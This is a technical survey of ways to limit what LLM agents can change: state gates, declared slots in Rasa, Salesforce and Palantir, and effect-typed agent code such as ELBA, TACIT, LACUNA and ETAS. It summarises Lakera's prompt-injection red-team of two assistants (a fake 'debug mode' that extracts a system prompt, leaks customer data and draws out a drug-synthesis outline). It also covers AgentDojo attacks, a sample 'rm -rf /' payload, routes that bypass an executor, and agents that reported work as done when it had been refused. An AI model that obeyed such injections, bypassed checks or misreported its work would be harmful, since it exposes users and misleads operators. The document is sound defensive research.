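Bai and Cai tested these two features separately and together in 46 test cases with GPT-5-mini. They counted an accepted output as good if it did the task well and leaked nothing private. Of the accepted outputs, 61% were good with no controls, 62% with the checks alone, 80% with only a restriction on what the model could see, and 78% with both. So the checks block illegal changes but don't much improve the legal ones.

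### When the stored state is wrong

An executor that relies on stored state is no more reliable than that state. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures how much this matters. In its main test, an agent carries out a purchasing project for a user. A brief lists the steps, such as choosing a vendor, and which steps must come before others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it. The agent succeeds only if it makes no mistakes throughout the conversation.

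The researchers kept the project the same and varied how its current state reached the agent. In the weakest version, the agent had only the transcript. In the second, it also saw an accurate checklist at every turn. In the third, the system told it what the state implied for the current request, for example that a step was already done. The strongest version added a gate that refused to record any step that was finished, cancelled or still waiting for another step. These are the success rates for projects with ten steps:

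| Model | Transcript | Checklist | Instruction | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |

The checklist helped less than one might expect. In one conversation, the agent wrote that the checklist already marked a step as done, then repeated the step.

The 98% reflects the gate more than the agents, because a simple program that attempts every request and remembers nothing would score 100% if the gate had a correct record of the project. The advantage of enforcement over instructions is also somewhat uncertain for the larger model. The main scoring counted a step as repeated if the agent quoted its completion code while declining to do it. When the researchers stopped counting these cases, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

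Enforcement helps when agents often break rules that can be checked against the stored state. The researchers also built a gate from the airline policy in τ²-bench, which tests how agents handle customer requests. The gate raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely tried anything the gate would have refused and made a mistake the gate could have caught in only 3.5% of its conversations.

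Enforcement hurt performance in a third test, PM-Bench, where the agent has to notice when something in a text means that a planned task is due. No stored record shows whether a task is due, so a language model judged this and the gate enforced its judgement. The smaller model scored 0.63 with only the transcript and 0.55 with enforcement. The gate refused about 22 of its choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

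The gate in the purchasing test also depended on a language model, which read the brief and worked out which steps had to come first. Across ten sets of conversations with the larger model, the agent failed 68 times to complete a step it should have completed. In 35 of those cases, the stored record wrongly marked the step as blocked and the gate gave no way to override it. The researchers then deliberately added errors to the record. With slightly less than one error per conversation, success fell from 98% to 72%, and with about two errors it fell to 41%.

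Small errors in interpreting requests also added up. The system used a language model to match each request to a step, and this model was almost always right when the requests followed a template. After another model reworded the requests, the matching was still right about 98% of the time, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. The agents that had only the transcript or the checklist did about as well as before. A shop can avoid much of this risk if its employees and its own database maintain the records that the executor checks against, because the executor's refusals then don't depend on how a model reads a conversation.

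The timing of a refusal notice can also affect what the agent tells the user. In the purchasing test, the gate reported a refusal only on the next turn, after the agent had already answered the user. With the smaller model, 70 of 86 refused attempts came with a reply that read as though the work was done. When the researchers sent the notice within the same turn, none of the 89 refusals came with such a reply. The refund assistant should likewise wait for the executor's decision before it tells a customer that the money is on its way.

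## Assistants in which the model fills only declared variables

Several companies sell software for building customer-service assistants in which the language model writes only to variables that the developer has declared. Rasa calls them slots, Salesforce calls them variables, and Palantir calls them application variables. They mostly hold facts about the current conversation, such as the amount a customer wants to transfer. The customer's account balance is stored in another system, which ordinary code updates after reading those variables.

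### Rasa's commands and flows

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes Rasa's system, CALM. The developer writes each task as a flow, a list of steps such as "collect the recipient", "collect the amount" and "initiate the transfer". The model reads the conversation and returns a few commands. If a customer asks to transfer 55 dollars to John, it returns `StartFlow(transfer_money)`, `SetSlot(recipient, John)` and `SetSlot(amount, 55)`. The executor is ordinary code called the dialogue manager. It validates the commands, stores the two values and works through the flow.

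The model has only seven commands. It can start a flow, set a slot, cancel a flow, ask the customer to clarify, hand over to a person, make small talk or look up an answer. It has no command for making the payment, which happens only when the flow reaches that step.

In a longer version of this flow, code checks the customer's balance after collecting the amount. If the balance is too low, the flow clears the amount and asks again. Otherwise it asks the customer to confirm, and makes the payment only if the answer is yes. But the model decides whether the customer's reply means yes or no. In another example from the paper, the assistant asks whether a customer is travelling in economy class, the customer answers "sadly", and the model correctly records this as true. Confirmations require the same kind of interpretation, so a misread reply could authorise a payment.

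Bocklisch and colleagues argue that a malicious user can't override the business logic through prompt injection, because the model's commands can't directly remove or alter a running flow. That is a good argument that no command can skip the balance check. But this restriction doesn't protect the values in the slots, which a flow may use to choose its next step.

Rasa's *Slots* explains how a developer decides which slots the model can write by giving each slot a mapping. With the mapping `from_llm`, the model may fill the slot at any point in the conversation, even when the flow hasn't asked for it. With only the mapping `controlled`, the value has to come from the developer's code, from a step in a flow, or from a button that the customer presses. Rasa's example of a controlled slot is `is_logged_in`. The model's write set is therefore the slots with a `from_llm` mapping.

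If the developer leaves the mapping out, Rasa uses `from_llm`, so forgetting the mapping for `is_logged_in` lets the model write to that variable. This default is riskier than the one in the role-playing game *Orchestrated Reality*, where a forgotten entry blocks a legitimate change.

Slots also have types, including text, true or false, a number, one value from a fixed list, and "any", which accepts everything. Separate validation rules set ranges, and Rasa immediately rejects any value that breaks a rule, whether the customer or the model supplied it. A rule can refer only to its own slot, so the developer can write "at most 100 dollars" as a rule but has to check "at most the customer's balance" in a step of the flow.

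Rasa's *Thinking CALMly* recommends giving the model as few slots as possible. If a customer of an online shop mentions "the leather bag", the model could fill in the product name, order number and order date, but it might combine details from two orders. Rasa advises having the model set only the order number and letting code fetch the rest. It also recommends flow guards, conditions that hide a flow from the model. For example, a guard can hide the option of talking to a live agent from customers who don't pay for premium service.

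A model restricted to a few commands can still handle fairly complicated conversations. Bocklisch and colleagues built a banking assistant this way that passed 95.8% of 71 test conversations with GPT-4. An older Rasa design, which sorted each message into one of a fixed list of categories, passed 47.9%. The developers built both assistants themselves and used the tests as a guide while doing so. They also didn't test the most relevant alternative, a model that calls tools freely.

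Rasa has since added something close to that alternative, called "ReAct sub agents" and still in beta, in which a model chooses its own tools in a loop until a task is done. One version is designed to fill particular slots, and Rasa automatically gives it a tool for setting each slot named in its stopping condition. But it can also call external tools, which may change a database regardless of which slots are listed. A developer who wants the limits of the original design has to restrict those tools separately.

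### Salesforce's Agent Script

Developers use the language Agent Script to define agents for Agentforce, the Salesforce platform from the first section. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, an agent can change a variable marked `mutable`, and a custom variable without that mark keeps its initial value. A `linked` variable takes its value from a source such as the ID of the current messaging session, and the agent cannot set it.

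The model's write set is usually smaller than the set of mutable variables, because the "agent" includes the developer's script as well as the model. The model can supply a value only if the developer gives it a tool built on the `setVariables` function. Salesforce gives the example `with first_name = ...`, where the three dots mark a value for the model to fill in. The script can also set variables itself, as in Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern*, where it looks up a customer's order and copies the result into `order_summary`. If the model triggers such a lookup, it causes the variable to change but doesn't write the new value.

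Salesforce's types are coarser than Rasa's. A variable can have a type such as text, number or date, but its declaration can't specify a range or a list of allowed values. One of Salesforce's examples is a text variable called `loyalty_tier`, whose description lists the tiers as Standard, Gold and Platinum VIP. The description is meant to guide the model, but if the developer let the model fill this variable, the type would also allow "Diamond".

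Agents do most of their work through actions, which run code or saved workflows and can change the company's database. The developer can bind an action's input to a variable. In a sample app described by Salesforce (2025), the action that creates a booking takes the customer's verified ID from a variable, so the model doesn't choose which customer the booking is for. If the developer leaves a required input unbound, the model supplies it.

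An action can also trigger another. In one Salesforce example, the model can call a tool named `GetOrderByOrderNumber`. The script then automatically runs `ScheduleOrder` and stores a delivery date. The model can't choose the second action's inputs, but it can cause an order to be scheduled by calling what looks like a lookup.

Developers can hide actions from the model with filters, which are conditions that begin with `available when`. Salesforce's *Enforce Business Rules with Variables and Action Filters* is a tutorial about a resort that gives Platinum customers a 500-dollar credit and Gold customers a 250-dollar credit. Without a filter, a customer could keep asking for more credits. The tutorial hides the action unless the customer has spent at least 25,000 dollars and a variable called `isCreditIssued` is false. After the first credit, the script sets that variable to true. The variable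 resets to false in every new session, however, so the same customer could return for another credit. Salesforce points this out and recommends checking stored records in real use.

The filter also doesn't limit the size of the credit. The $500 and $250 figures appear only in the model's instructions, and the model supplies the amount to the action. If a Gold customer persuades the model to enter $5,000, nothing in the tutorial's script stops it, although the workflow behind the action might. A safer version would calculate the amount in the script and bind the action's input to it.

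Filters are only as reliable as the variables they read. One Salesforce example offers the action `admin_override` only when `user_role` is "admin", and a separate one declares `user_role` as mutable. This is safe as long as only trusted code writes that variable. If a developer added it to a `setVariables` tool, a customer could try to persuade the model to set it to "admin". The same applies to Rasa's flow guards, so the model should not be able to write any variable that controls access.

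### Palantir's application variables

Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, has a simpler version. In its *Application state*, each variable holds either text or a set of objects from the company's data. Code can update a variable with the output of a query or function. The model can update it only if the developer adds it to a tool for that purpose. A separate setting determines whether the model can see the current value.

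The three systems divide the writes as follows:

| System | The model can supply | Only code or a person can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rasa CALM | slots mapped `from_llm`, which is the default | slots mapped only `controlled` |
| Agent Script | variables marked with three dots in a `setVariables` tool, and action inputs left to the model | linked variables, other mutable variables, and action inputs bound to them |
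| Palantir | variables added to the update tool | all other application variables |

### Lakera's attack on two car-shopping assistants

In September 2025, the security company Lakera attacked two mock car-shopping assistants that Rasa had built for the test, and wrote a report that Rasa publishes. Both assistants could recommend cars, calculate financing, assess whether a customer would qualify for a loan, and search dealers' stock and the web. In the flow-based assistant, the model proposed which flow to start and which slots to fill, and the replies came from templates. In the prompt-driven assistant, the model chose the tools and wrote the replies, under a system prompt with an instruction to stay on topic.

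Lakera's testers attacked both through the chat and rated the severity of what they found in seven categories:

| What the testers tried to get | Prompt-driven | Flow-based |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to injected instructions | High | Medium |
| Advice on crime or other dangerous acts | High | Low |
| Copyrighted text | High | Low |
| Misuse of the assistant's functions | High | Low |
| Private or internal information | High | None |
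| Hateful or otherwise unsafe content | High | None |
| Disruption of the service | High | None |

When the testers pasted a fake system prompt with an invented "debug mode" into the prompt-driven assistant, it printed its real instructions and its list of tools. It also revealed other customers' credit scores. Over several turns, the testers moved the conversation from cars to chemistry, and the assistant gave them an outline of how to make methamphetamine.

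Most of the flow-based assistant's failures came from its rephraser, an optional component in which a model rewords the template replies to suit the conversation. The rephraser's prompt included up to 90 characters of each earlier exchange, and the testers hid instructions in that text. They got the assistant to call itself "AceCryptoBot", add emojis and reply in Spanish. They also fit a longer instruction into the 90 characters by writing it in Chinese, which got the assistant to insert a line from a Taylor Swift song.

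These changes are harmless, but Bocklisch and colleagues warn that a rephrased reply may not keep the meaning of the original. In the refund assistant, a customer could read that a refund had gone through when no code had paid it. The developer can turn the rephraser off for all replies or for individual ones.

The testers also packed triggers for many flows into one message of at most 420 characters, and the assistant responded to all of them in a single turn. An attacker could use this to raise the operator's costs while staying under a limit on the number of messages. Checking each command separately wouldn't prevent this, because customers are allowed to start each of those flows.

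The flow-based assistant was less flexible. It sometimes asked the same question repeatedly, and it turned away a financing question that the prompt-driven assistant answered in detail. The prompt-driven assistant also handled a family's complicated requirements better, though it took more turns to get customers to their goal. The report describes a trade-off in which the rigid flows sometimes made the assistant less helpful. However, Goerz (2025), in *Rasa Agent Significantly Outperforms Prompt-Based LLM in Security Test*, writes on Rasa's website that the report found no sacrifice of flexibility.

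The difference in the table is large, but it is weak evidence for declared slots in particular. Rasa, which sells one of the two designs, planned the comparison and built the assistants. The ratings are the testers' judgements, and the report doesn't give the share of attacks that succeeded. Neither assistant had the extra filters that Lakera recommends for real deployments, which would probably have helped the prompt-driven one more. Some of the prompt-driven assistant's failures also came from poor construction. It could look up any customer's finances, which no sensible lender would allow, and the 45-second stall that blocked all users came from how Rasa had programmed it to handle requests. The report acknowledges both points.

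The two assistants also differed in more than their slots. Most of the categories concern what an assistant says, and fixed templates would prevent most hate speech and song lyrics even if the model could write to every variable. To measure the effect of declarations alone, researchers could build four assistants with the same tools, one for each combination of having or lacking templates and declared slots. They could start from the code for Rasa's two assistants, which is public.

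No such test seems to exist yet. *Why AI Agent Architecture Matters More Than You Think* (Goerz, 2025) still relied on Lakera's 2025 results after an update in November 2026. Lakera's report uses the category "application and agent abuse" for misuse of the assistant's functions. The article renames this category "data exposure" and explains the low rating with "no cross-user leakage". It omits the actual reason for the rating, which was that one message could trigger many flows.

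Independent researchers have found flaws in Agentforce, mainly ones that leak data. Limiting which variables a model can write does not stop it from revealing data it can read. Noma disclosed an attack through a web form in 2025, and OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records that Capsule Security also extracted company data through public forms. Salesforce patched that flaw. NHI Mgmt Group briefly lists three more Agentforce flaws, since fixed, that let attackers leak customer data and send phishing messages under the agent's identity. A declaration could block the phishing messages, but only if the developer counts sending a message as a change of state.

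## Effect types for code that an agent writes

Slots and commands suit tasks that a developer can lay out in advance. For tasks that need loops, sorting or calculations on intermediate results, an agent can do more by writing a program. A type checker examines the whole program before any of it runs and rejects it if its type shows an effect that nobody granted. If an executor instead checked each change as the program made it, any changes before a refused one would already have happened.

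Haskell suits this approach because its types, like Koka's, show whether code can do anything besides compute a value. *Language-Based Agent Control*, which describes a Haskell system named ELBA, gives the example of a calculator on a public website. The developer's code passes the user's question to a function named `agent` and expects an `Int`, a whole number, in return. The model responds with a Haskell expression, such as `factorial 5` if the user asks for the factorial of 5. This expression has the type `Int`, so ELBA runs it and returns 120.

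A hostile user might ask the calculator to delete every file on the server first. If the model complies, it might write:

```haskell
do system "rm -rf /"; return (factorial 5)
```

The function `system` runs a shell command, and its type carries the label `IO`, for input and output. A program that performs an `IO` operation gets the same label, so this program has the type `IO Int`. The developer asked for an `Int`, so the checker rejects the program and the files remain intact. ELBA sends the compiler's error message to the model, which can try again.

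### A bibliography agent

The calculator needs no effects at all, but most agents need a few. The main example in *Language-Based Agent Control* is an agent that searches DBLP, a database of computer science papers, and saves references to a file. Language models sometimes invent references, so the developer wants every saved entry to come from DBLP. The developer writes a small library, which in simplified form looks like this:

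```haskell
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

Each line gives a function's name, what it takes and what it returns. A DOI is a paper's permanent identifier, and `()` means the function returns nothing. The developer defined the effect type `BibIO`, which only these three operations produce. Only code inside the library can create the `Trusted` wrapper, so the agent's program can get a `Trusted Bib` only by fetching an entry from DBLP.

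The developer asks the agent for a program of type `BibIO ()`. If the user wants the earliest paper on differential privacy, the model might write:

```haskell
do dois <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   bibs <- mapM dblpFetchBib dois
   appendToBibFile (minimumBy (comparing year) bibs)
```

This program searches, fetches every result and saves the one with the earliest year. The checker accepts it because its only effects come from the three approved functions, and sorting and comparing have none. If the model instead makes up an entry and saves it with Haskell's standard `writeFile`, the checker rejects the program because `writeFile` has the effect `IO`, which doesn't match `BibIO`. Passing the invented entry to `appendToBibFile` fails too, because the entry is plain text and the function accepts only a `Trusted Bib`.

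A developer could get the same guarantee without types by offering a single tool that fetches an entry and saves it in one step, but the model would then have to read the entries itself to find the earliest one.

The researchers tested the bibliography agent on 100 computer science topics with Claude Sonnet 5. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong. That agent wrote its citations from search results and memory, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the types from the effect of fetching entries directly. The fetch-and-save tool would presumably have made no errors either. The difference in resource use is stronger evidence for writing programs, since the ordinary agent made about 4 times as many model calls and used about 65 times as many input tokens.

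The types guarantee where an entry came from, but a program can still save a genuine entry about the wrong topic.

### From one program to a whole agent

An agent usually needs to see results before it decides what to do next. ELBA allows this by letting the generated program call `agent` again. A program might run one search, put the first result into a new prompt and ask the model for another program to finish the job. Haskell infers that the new program must also have the type `BibIO ()`, so it has the same limits as the first. A program can give its sub-agent a stricter type, such as one with no effects, but not a looser one.

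*Language-Based Agent Control* proves that any property Haskell guarantees for well-typed programs also holds for programs that contain agent calls, whatever code the model writes. The proof replaces each call to `agent` with an ordinary function that asks the model for code, checks the code's type and runs it. The replacement has the same type as the original call, so the result is an ordinary well-typed program, and Haskell's guarantees apply to it. Generated code can contain further agent calls, so the proof repeats the replacement by induction on how deeply the calls nest.

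The theorem can't add guarantees that the host language lacks. Standard Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` function hides an effect inside code whose type shows none. ELBA's developers can exclude it and similar features by compiling agent code as Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language. The theorem also doesn't cover the developer's library. If `appendToBibFile` had a bug that corrupted entries, every program that used it would still pass.

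To test ELBA against prompt injection, the researchers used the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in what an agent reads. They connected ELBA to LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. LIO does its checking at run time, and the types make sure that the program performs its effects through LIO. All four models resisted all 105 standard attacks even without LIO's policies, so the researchers simulated a worse case in which sub-agents always received the injected text as their instructions. They ran the 105 combinations of task and attack seven times:

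| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 100% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 100% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 100% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 100% | 67% | 40% |

The policies stopped every attack but also blocked a lot of legitimate work. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL, a 2025 system in which the model writes its whole program before it reads any untrusted data, completed 4 to 6, depending on the model. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again as data comes in. Type errors caused few retries, about 0.1 per run on average.

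### Capabilities in Scala types

A Haskell effect type shows which kind of effect a program can have. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, also records which particular resources a piece of code can use. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system named TACIT. The agent runs in its usual loop but acts by submitting short Scala programs, which TACIT compiles before running them.

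In TACIT, a capability is an ordinary value in the program. Suppose `f` is a capability for one file. A function that takes text and writes it to that file has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. The braces list the capabilities the function can use. A function whose type has a plain arrow, such as `String -> String`, can't use any capabilities, so it can't write a file, print or contact a server.

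TACIT uses plain arrows to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, it gets the text inside a wrapper named `Classified`. The program can transform the text with the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only plain-arrow functions and wraps the result again. If `secret` holds a wrapped password, the compiler accepts

```scala
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)
```

and rejects

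```scala
secret.map(text => f.write(text))
```

because the function in the second program uses `f`. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user's own terminal shows the text. To summarise a secret document, the program sends it to a second model that the user trusts, and the summary comes back wrapped.

Capabilities also expire. A program gets access to a folder by calling `requestFileSystem` with a block of code, and the access ends when that block finishes. If the block returns a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects it because the function's type would have to mention a capability that no longer exists.

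Several features of ordinary Scala let a program use a capability that its type doesn't show. They include unchecked casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a different type, and reflection, which finds and calls code by name while the program runs. TACIT compiles agent code in a "safe mode" that bans both. Safe mode also bans library code unless it follows the same rules or a programmer has vouched for its safety. It can't ban exceptions, since even dividing by zero raises one, so TACIT catches them at run time. Scala can't control other programs that the agent starts, so the developer has to list the permitted commands. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the type system underneath capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues haven't yet proved that safe mode provides all the guarantees it is meant to.

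Odersky and colleagues tested whether an agent would leak secrets from a software project. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections to make 120 trials, then added 11 malicious requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have authority. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything in the 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 of the malicious requests, and MiniMax leaked them in 8 of those requests and 3 of the injection trials. The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83% without it, though the researchers suggest that the 83% may be low because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

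This experiment measured leaks, so it doesn't show how well capabilities prevent unwanted changes. AgentDojo's standard tasks come closer to testing this, since many of the attacks try to make the agent send money or messages. TACIT stopped all but one of the attacks there. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review containing the attacker's recommendation of a different hotel, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

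TACIT's and CaMeL's success rates on the ordinary AgentDojo tasks differ widely, in both directions, although Odersky and colleagues describe them as comparable. With the model o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

The agents did about as well writing Scala as calling tools. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% of a set of real software bugs with TACIT and 43.3% without it. Compiling a program took less than a second, and at most 8% of the programs in the τ²-bench tests needed a retry.

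### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the model call inside a running Scala program, much as ELBA does in Haskell. The generated code can use any variable or function in scope at the call.

One of their examples shows why it matters that the compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole. A program has a variable `balance` with the value 100. It asks the model for code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as an `Int`. The model writes a line that subtracts 50, then one that produces the text "remaining: 50". Text is not an `Int`, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance is still 100. If the system had found the mistake only while running the code, it would already have subtracted the 50, and a retry could have subtracted it again.

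If the model had returned the number, the code would have passed and changed the balance, even though its type was `Int`. In Haskell, that type would rule out the change. In LACUNA's basic mode, the write set is in effect every mutable variable in scope for the generated code, so a developer must choose carefully where to call the model. Capture checking is optional, and Zhao and colleagues recommend safe mode to block reflection and the launching of outside programs.

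The compiler correctly accepted or rejected each of about 400 hand-prepared combinations of host code and generated code. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. According to the paper, its types can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability that the task needs.

LACUNA lowered task success more than TACIT did. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. The paper calls these results "on par", but a gap of 14 points seems too large for that description. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models write Scala less well than Python because their training data contains less of it. But TACIT's agents also wrote Scala, and their success rate didn't fall on the same benchmark, so some of the gap probably comes from the smaller model or from the way LACUNA organises the conversation.

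A weak model can get stuck. The compiler rejected 89% of the programs that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for telecom customer service. Those programs did no harm, but most turns of the conversation made no progress.

### Effects in a required order

Some rules concern the order of effects. A coding agent may be allowed both to ask for approval and to change files, but it should ask first. Such rules are easy to lose when one agent delegates to another. In a bug report about the coding agent Goose, a user had set the main agent to ask before using sensitive tools, but a sub-agent used them without asking.

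*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new programming language in which a function's type lists the operations it can request. In the paper's example, a function named `apply` requests a person's approval for a patch (a set of changes to code) and then writes the patch to the repository. Its type includes the list `![Approval.request, Repo.apply]`. The compiler would reject the function if it requested an operation outside this list.

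The compiler also keeps a summary of the sequences in which a piece of code can make its requests. Write $g$ for a request for approval and $w$ for a request to write. If the person refuses, `apply` requests only $g$, and otherwise it requests $g$ and then $w$. The set of possible sequences is therefore $A = \{g,\ gw\}$. The developer's rule is that a write must follow a request for approval. It permits a set $P$ containing the empty sequence and every sequence of these two requests that starts with $g$. The compiler checks that

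$$\text{Pref}(A) \subseteq P,$$

where $\text{Pref}(A)$ contains every sequence in $A$ and every shorter sequence with which one begins. It includes the shorter sequences because a program can stop partway.

The compiler proves the rule for `apply`, since both of its sequences start with $g$. If a developer moved the write before the request for approval, the only complete sequence would be $wg$, and the compiler would reject the code. If the code instead requested $gw$ in one branch and $wg$ in the other, and the choice depended on user input, the compiler couldn't determine which branch would run. It would then accept the code and attach a run-time monitor. The monitor tracks whether the program has requested approval and stops the program if it tries to write first.

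This rule requires only a request for approval, so it allows a write even if the answer is no. It also allows any number of writes after a single request. In the example, an ordinary `if` statement checks the answer, and the software that runs the program has to check that the person approved this particular patch.

ETAS also lets a developer replace an operation for testing. In a dry run, a handler intercepts the write request and lets the program continue without changing any files. Most effect systems would then drop the write from the function's type, because it no longer reaches the outside world. ETAS drops it from the list of outside effects but keeps it in the summary. A program that writes without requesting permission therefore fails the check in a dry run too, before anyone uses it on real files.

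Tan and colleagues prove, for a small core version of the language, that a program's requests always match its summary and obey the rule, with the monitor's help where necessary. They also prove that every change that reaches the outside world is in the function's list of effects. ETAS is a new language, so it can leave out features like `unsafePerformIO`, but the proofs assume that the software that carries out each operation has no unreported effects.

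The safety tests are small, and none involved an attacker. The compiler accepted two correct programs and rejected four with deliberate errors, such as a missing approval. Part of a coding agent written in ETAS also behaved as expected in 10 scenarios that used scripted replies instead of a live model.

Developers write most ETAS code, and the model chooses among listed tools or returns data of a declared type. The agent writes code when it revises its own instructions and procedures, and the compiler checks each revision against rules that the agent can't edit. Over five revisions, one agent's accuracy on 256 questions about financial reports rose from 69.9% to 78.9%. The compiler can also use type information to leave unneeded tools and data out of prompts. This cut input tokens by 68% across 12 test programs.

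### Checks before and during a run

A type checker covers every path through a program, including branches that rarely run. But it works before the program has read any data, so it usually can't check a rule that depends on a particular amount, file path or answer from a user. This is why all of these systems also check some things at run time:

| Rule | Before the program runs | While it runs |
|---|---|---|
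| Save only DBLP entries | The program saves only values of type `Trusted Bib` | No further check |
| Stay inside one folder | The program uses only file capabilities it received | The library checks where each path leads |
| Ask before writing | The compiler looks at every possible order of requests | A monitor covers the orders it can't rule out |
| Refund at most 100 dollars | The program changes the refund only through an approved function | That function checks the amount |

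ELBA enforces the folder rule with checks at both compile time and run time. In its file library, a program can't open a file by giving its name as text. It needs a value of type `Path`, which it can get only by starting from a folder that the developer granted. The compiler enforces this requirement. But a file inside the folder may be a link to a file outside it, and only the library can follow the link at run time and refuse access.

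More detailed types could move some of these checks to compile time. Zhao and colleagues propose adding refinement types, which attach a condition to a type, such as "a whole number from 0 to 10,000". The compiler would then reject any program if it couldn't prove that the condition holds. If the amount came from a customer's message, the program would still have to test it at run time, but the compiler could make sure that the program included the test.

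Run-time checks can again leave work half finished. Suppose a program for the refund assistant closes the case and then tries to set a refund of 150 dollars. The types are correct, so the program starts, but the library rejects the amount after the case has closed. A library author can avoid this by having the approved functions add changes to a list instead of making them. When the program finishes, the executor can treat the list like any other proposal. The agent can still use loops and calculations in its code.

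### Effects for single variables

Most effects in these systems are coarser than the typed effects in the refund assistant's declaration. The type `BibIO` shows that a program may use any of three operations, but not which of them it uses. A TACIT capability for the folder `/data` covers every file in it.

A library author can make the effects as narrow as a declaration by writing one function for each variable that may change. The shop's library could have an effect type `CaseIO` and three functions that produce changes, `setStatus`, `setRefund` and `setNote`. Without a function for `customer_tier`, a program of type `CaseIO ()` couldn't change the tier directly, and the frame property would hold as long as the three functions did only what their names suggest. For the amount, the author could define a type `Refund` whose values, as with `Trusted`, only the library can create, after checking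 that the number is between 0 and 10,000 cents.

A single effect type for the whole case record would not reveal the refund tool's hidden promotion to gold, because `setRefund` would have the type `CaseIO` with or without the promotion. A separate effect for each variable would reveal it. In ETAS, the compiler would reject a declaration of `setRefund` that listed `Refund.set` but not `Tier.set`. The promotion could then stay hidden only in the code that carries out `Refund.set`, which the compiler doesn't examine.

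Writing such libraries takes some work, though perhaps not much more than describing tools in JSON. TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the airline and retail libraries for τ²-bench add a few hundred lines each. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could help write them, provided a person reviews the result before the agent runs.

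## What the guarantee depends on

Suppose an attacker has complete control over what the refund assistant's model writes, and wants to change `customer_tier`, which the declaration doesn't list. The argument that the attacker must fail has five premises:

1. Every route from the model's output to the state passes through the executor.
2. The executor applies a change only if the declaration allows it.
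3. The declaration lists everything that each permitted operation changes, and the attacker can't edit it.
4. Changing one variable doesn't change another.
5. No declared effect is so general that it amounts to running any code the model writes.

If all five conditions hold, the attacker can act only through the executor, the executor makes only listed changes, and no listed change reaches the tier. The tier therefore keeps its value. This guarantee is called the frame property.

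None of the premises concerns the model, so the developer doesn't have to check them again when a new model replaces the old one. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, prove a more ambitious theorem of this kind. In their system, an agent works under a formal contract, such as a travel budget of 2,000 euros. With every tool call, it must submit a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The theorem covers every agent, including a malicious one. It assumes, among other things, that the proof checker is sound, that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do, and that the agent can't bypass the Airlock.

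### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that every route from model output to state passes through the executor. Saltzer and Schroeder named the principle in 1975. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies it to agents and stresses that a system must check every attempt to use a resource, not just the first.

A developer can easily leave a route around the executor open by accident. Suppose the shop gives the refund assistant a second tool, which fetches a courier's tracking page from a web address that the model supplies. The shop's staff website is on the same network, and opening one of its addresses promotes a customer to gold. If the model supplies that address, the customer's tier changes without the executor receiving a proposal that it could refuse. The developer may have thought the tool was safe because it was only meant to read pages.

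Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, argue that developers should identify routes by their effect rather than by tool name. Email, a web request, a browser and a shell command can all send the same customer record to an outsider, so a check on the email tool achieves little if the other routes are open.

If an agent can bypass the checks on one route, the checks on other routes also become unreliable. Suppose the Airlock's ledger shows that an agent has committed 900 of its 2,000 euros, but the agent also has the password to the payment account and uses it to pay 1,500 euros directly. The ledger still shows 900, so the Airlock can correctly approve another payment of 1,000, bringing total spending to 3,400 euros. An agent that could edit the ledger could also overspend by erasing an old entry.

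Ciliberto and colleagues recommend removing the agent's direct access. The agent runs in an isolated container with no network connection, except to its model provider if the contract allows it, and only the Airlock's own code can use the passwords. They explain that adding the agent's direct actions to the tool descriptions, so that the proofs account for them, would not work. If the agent can break the budget at any time, it can do so during any tool call, so no call is provably safe and the Airlock refuses them all.

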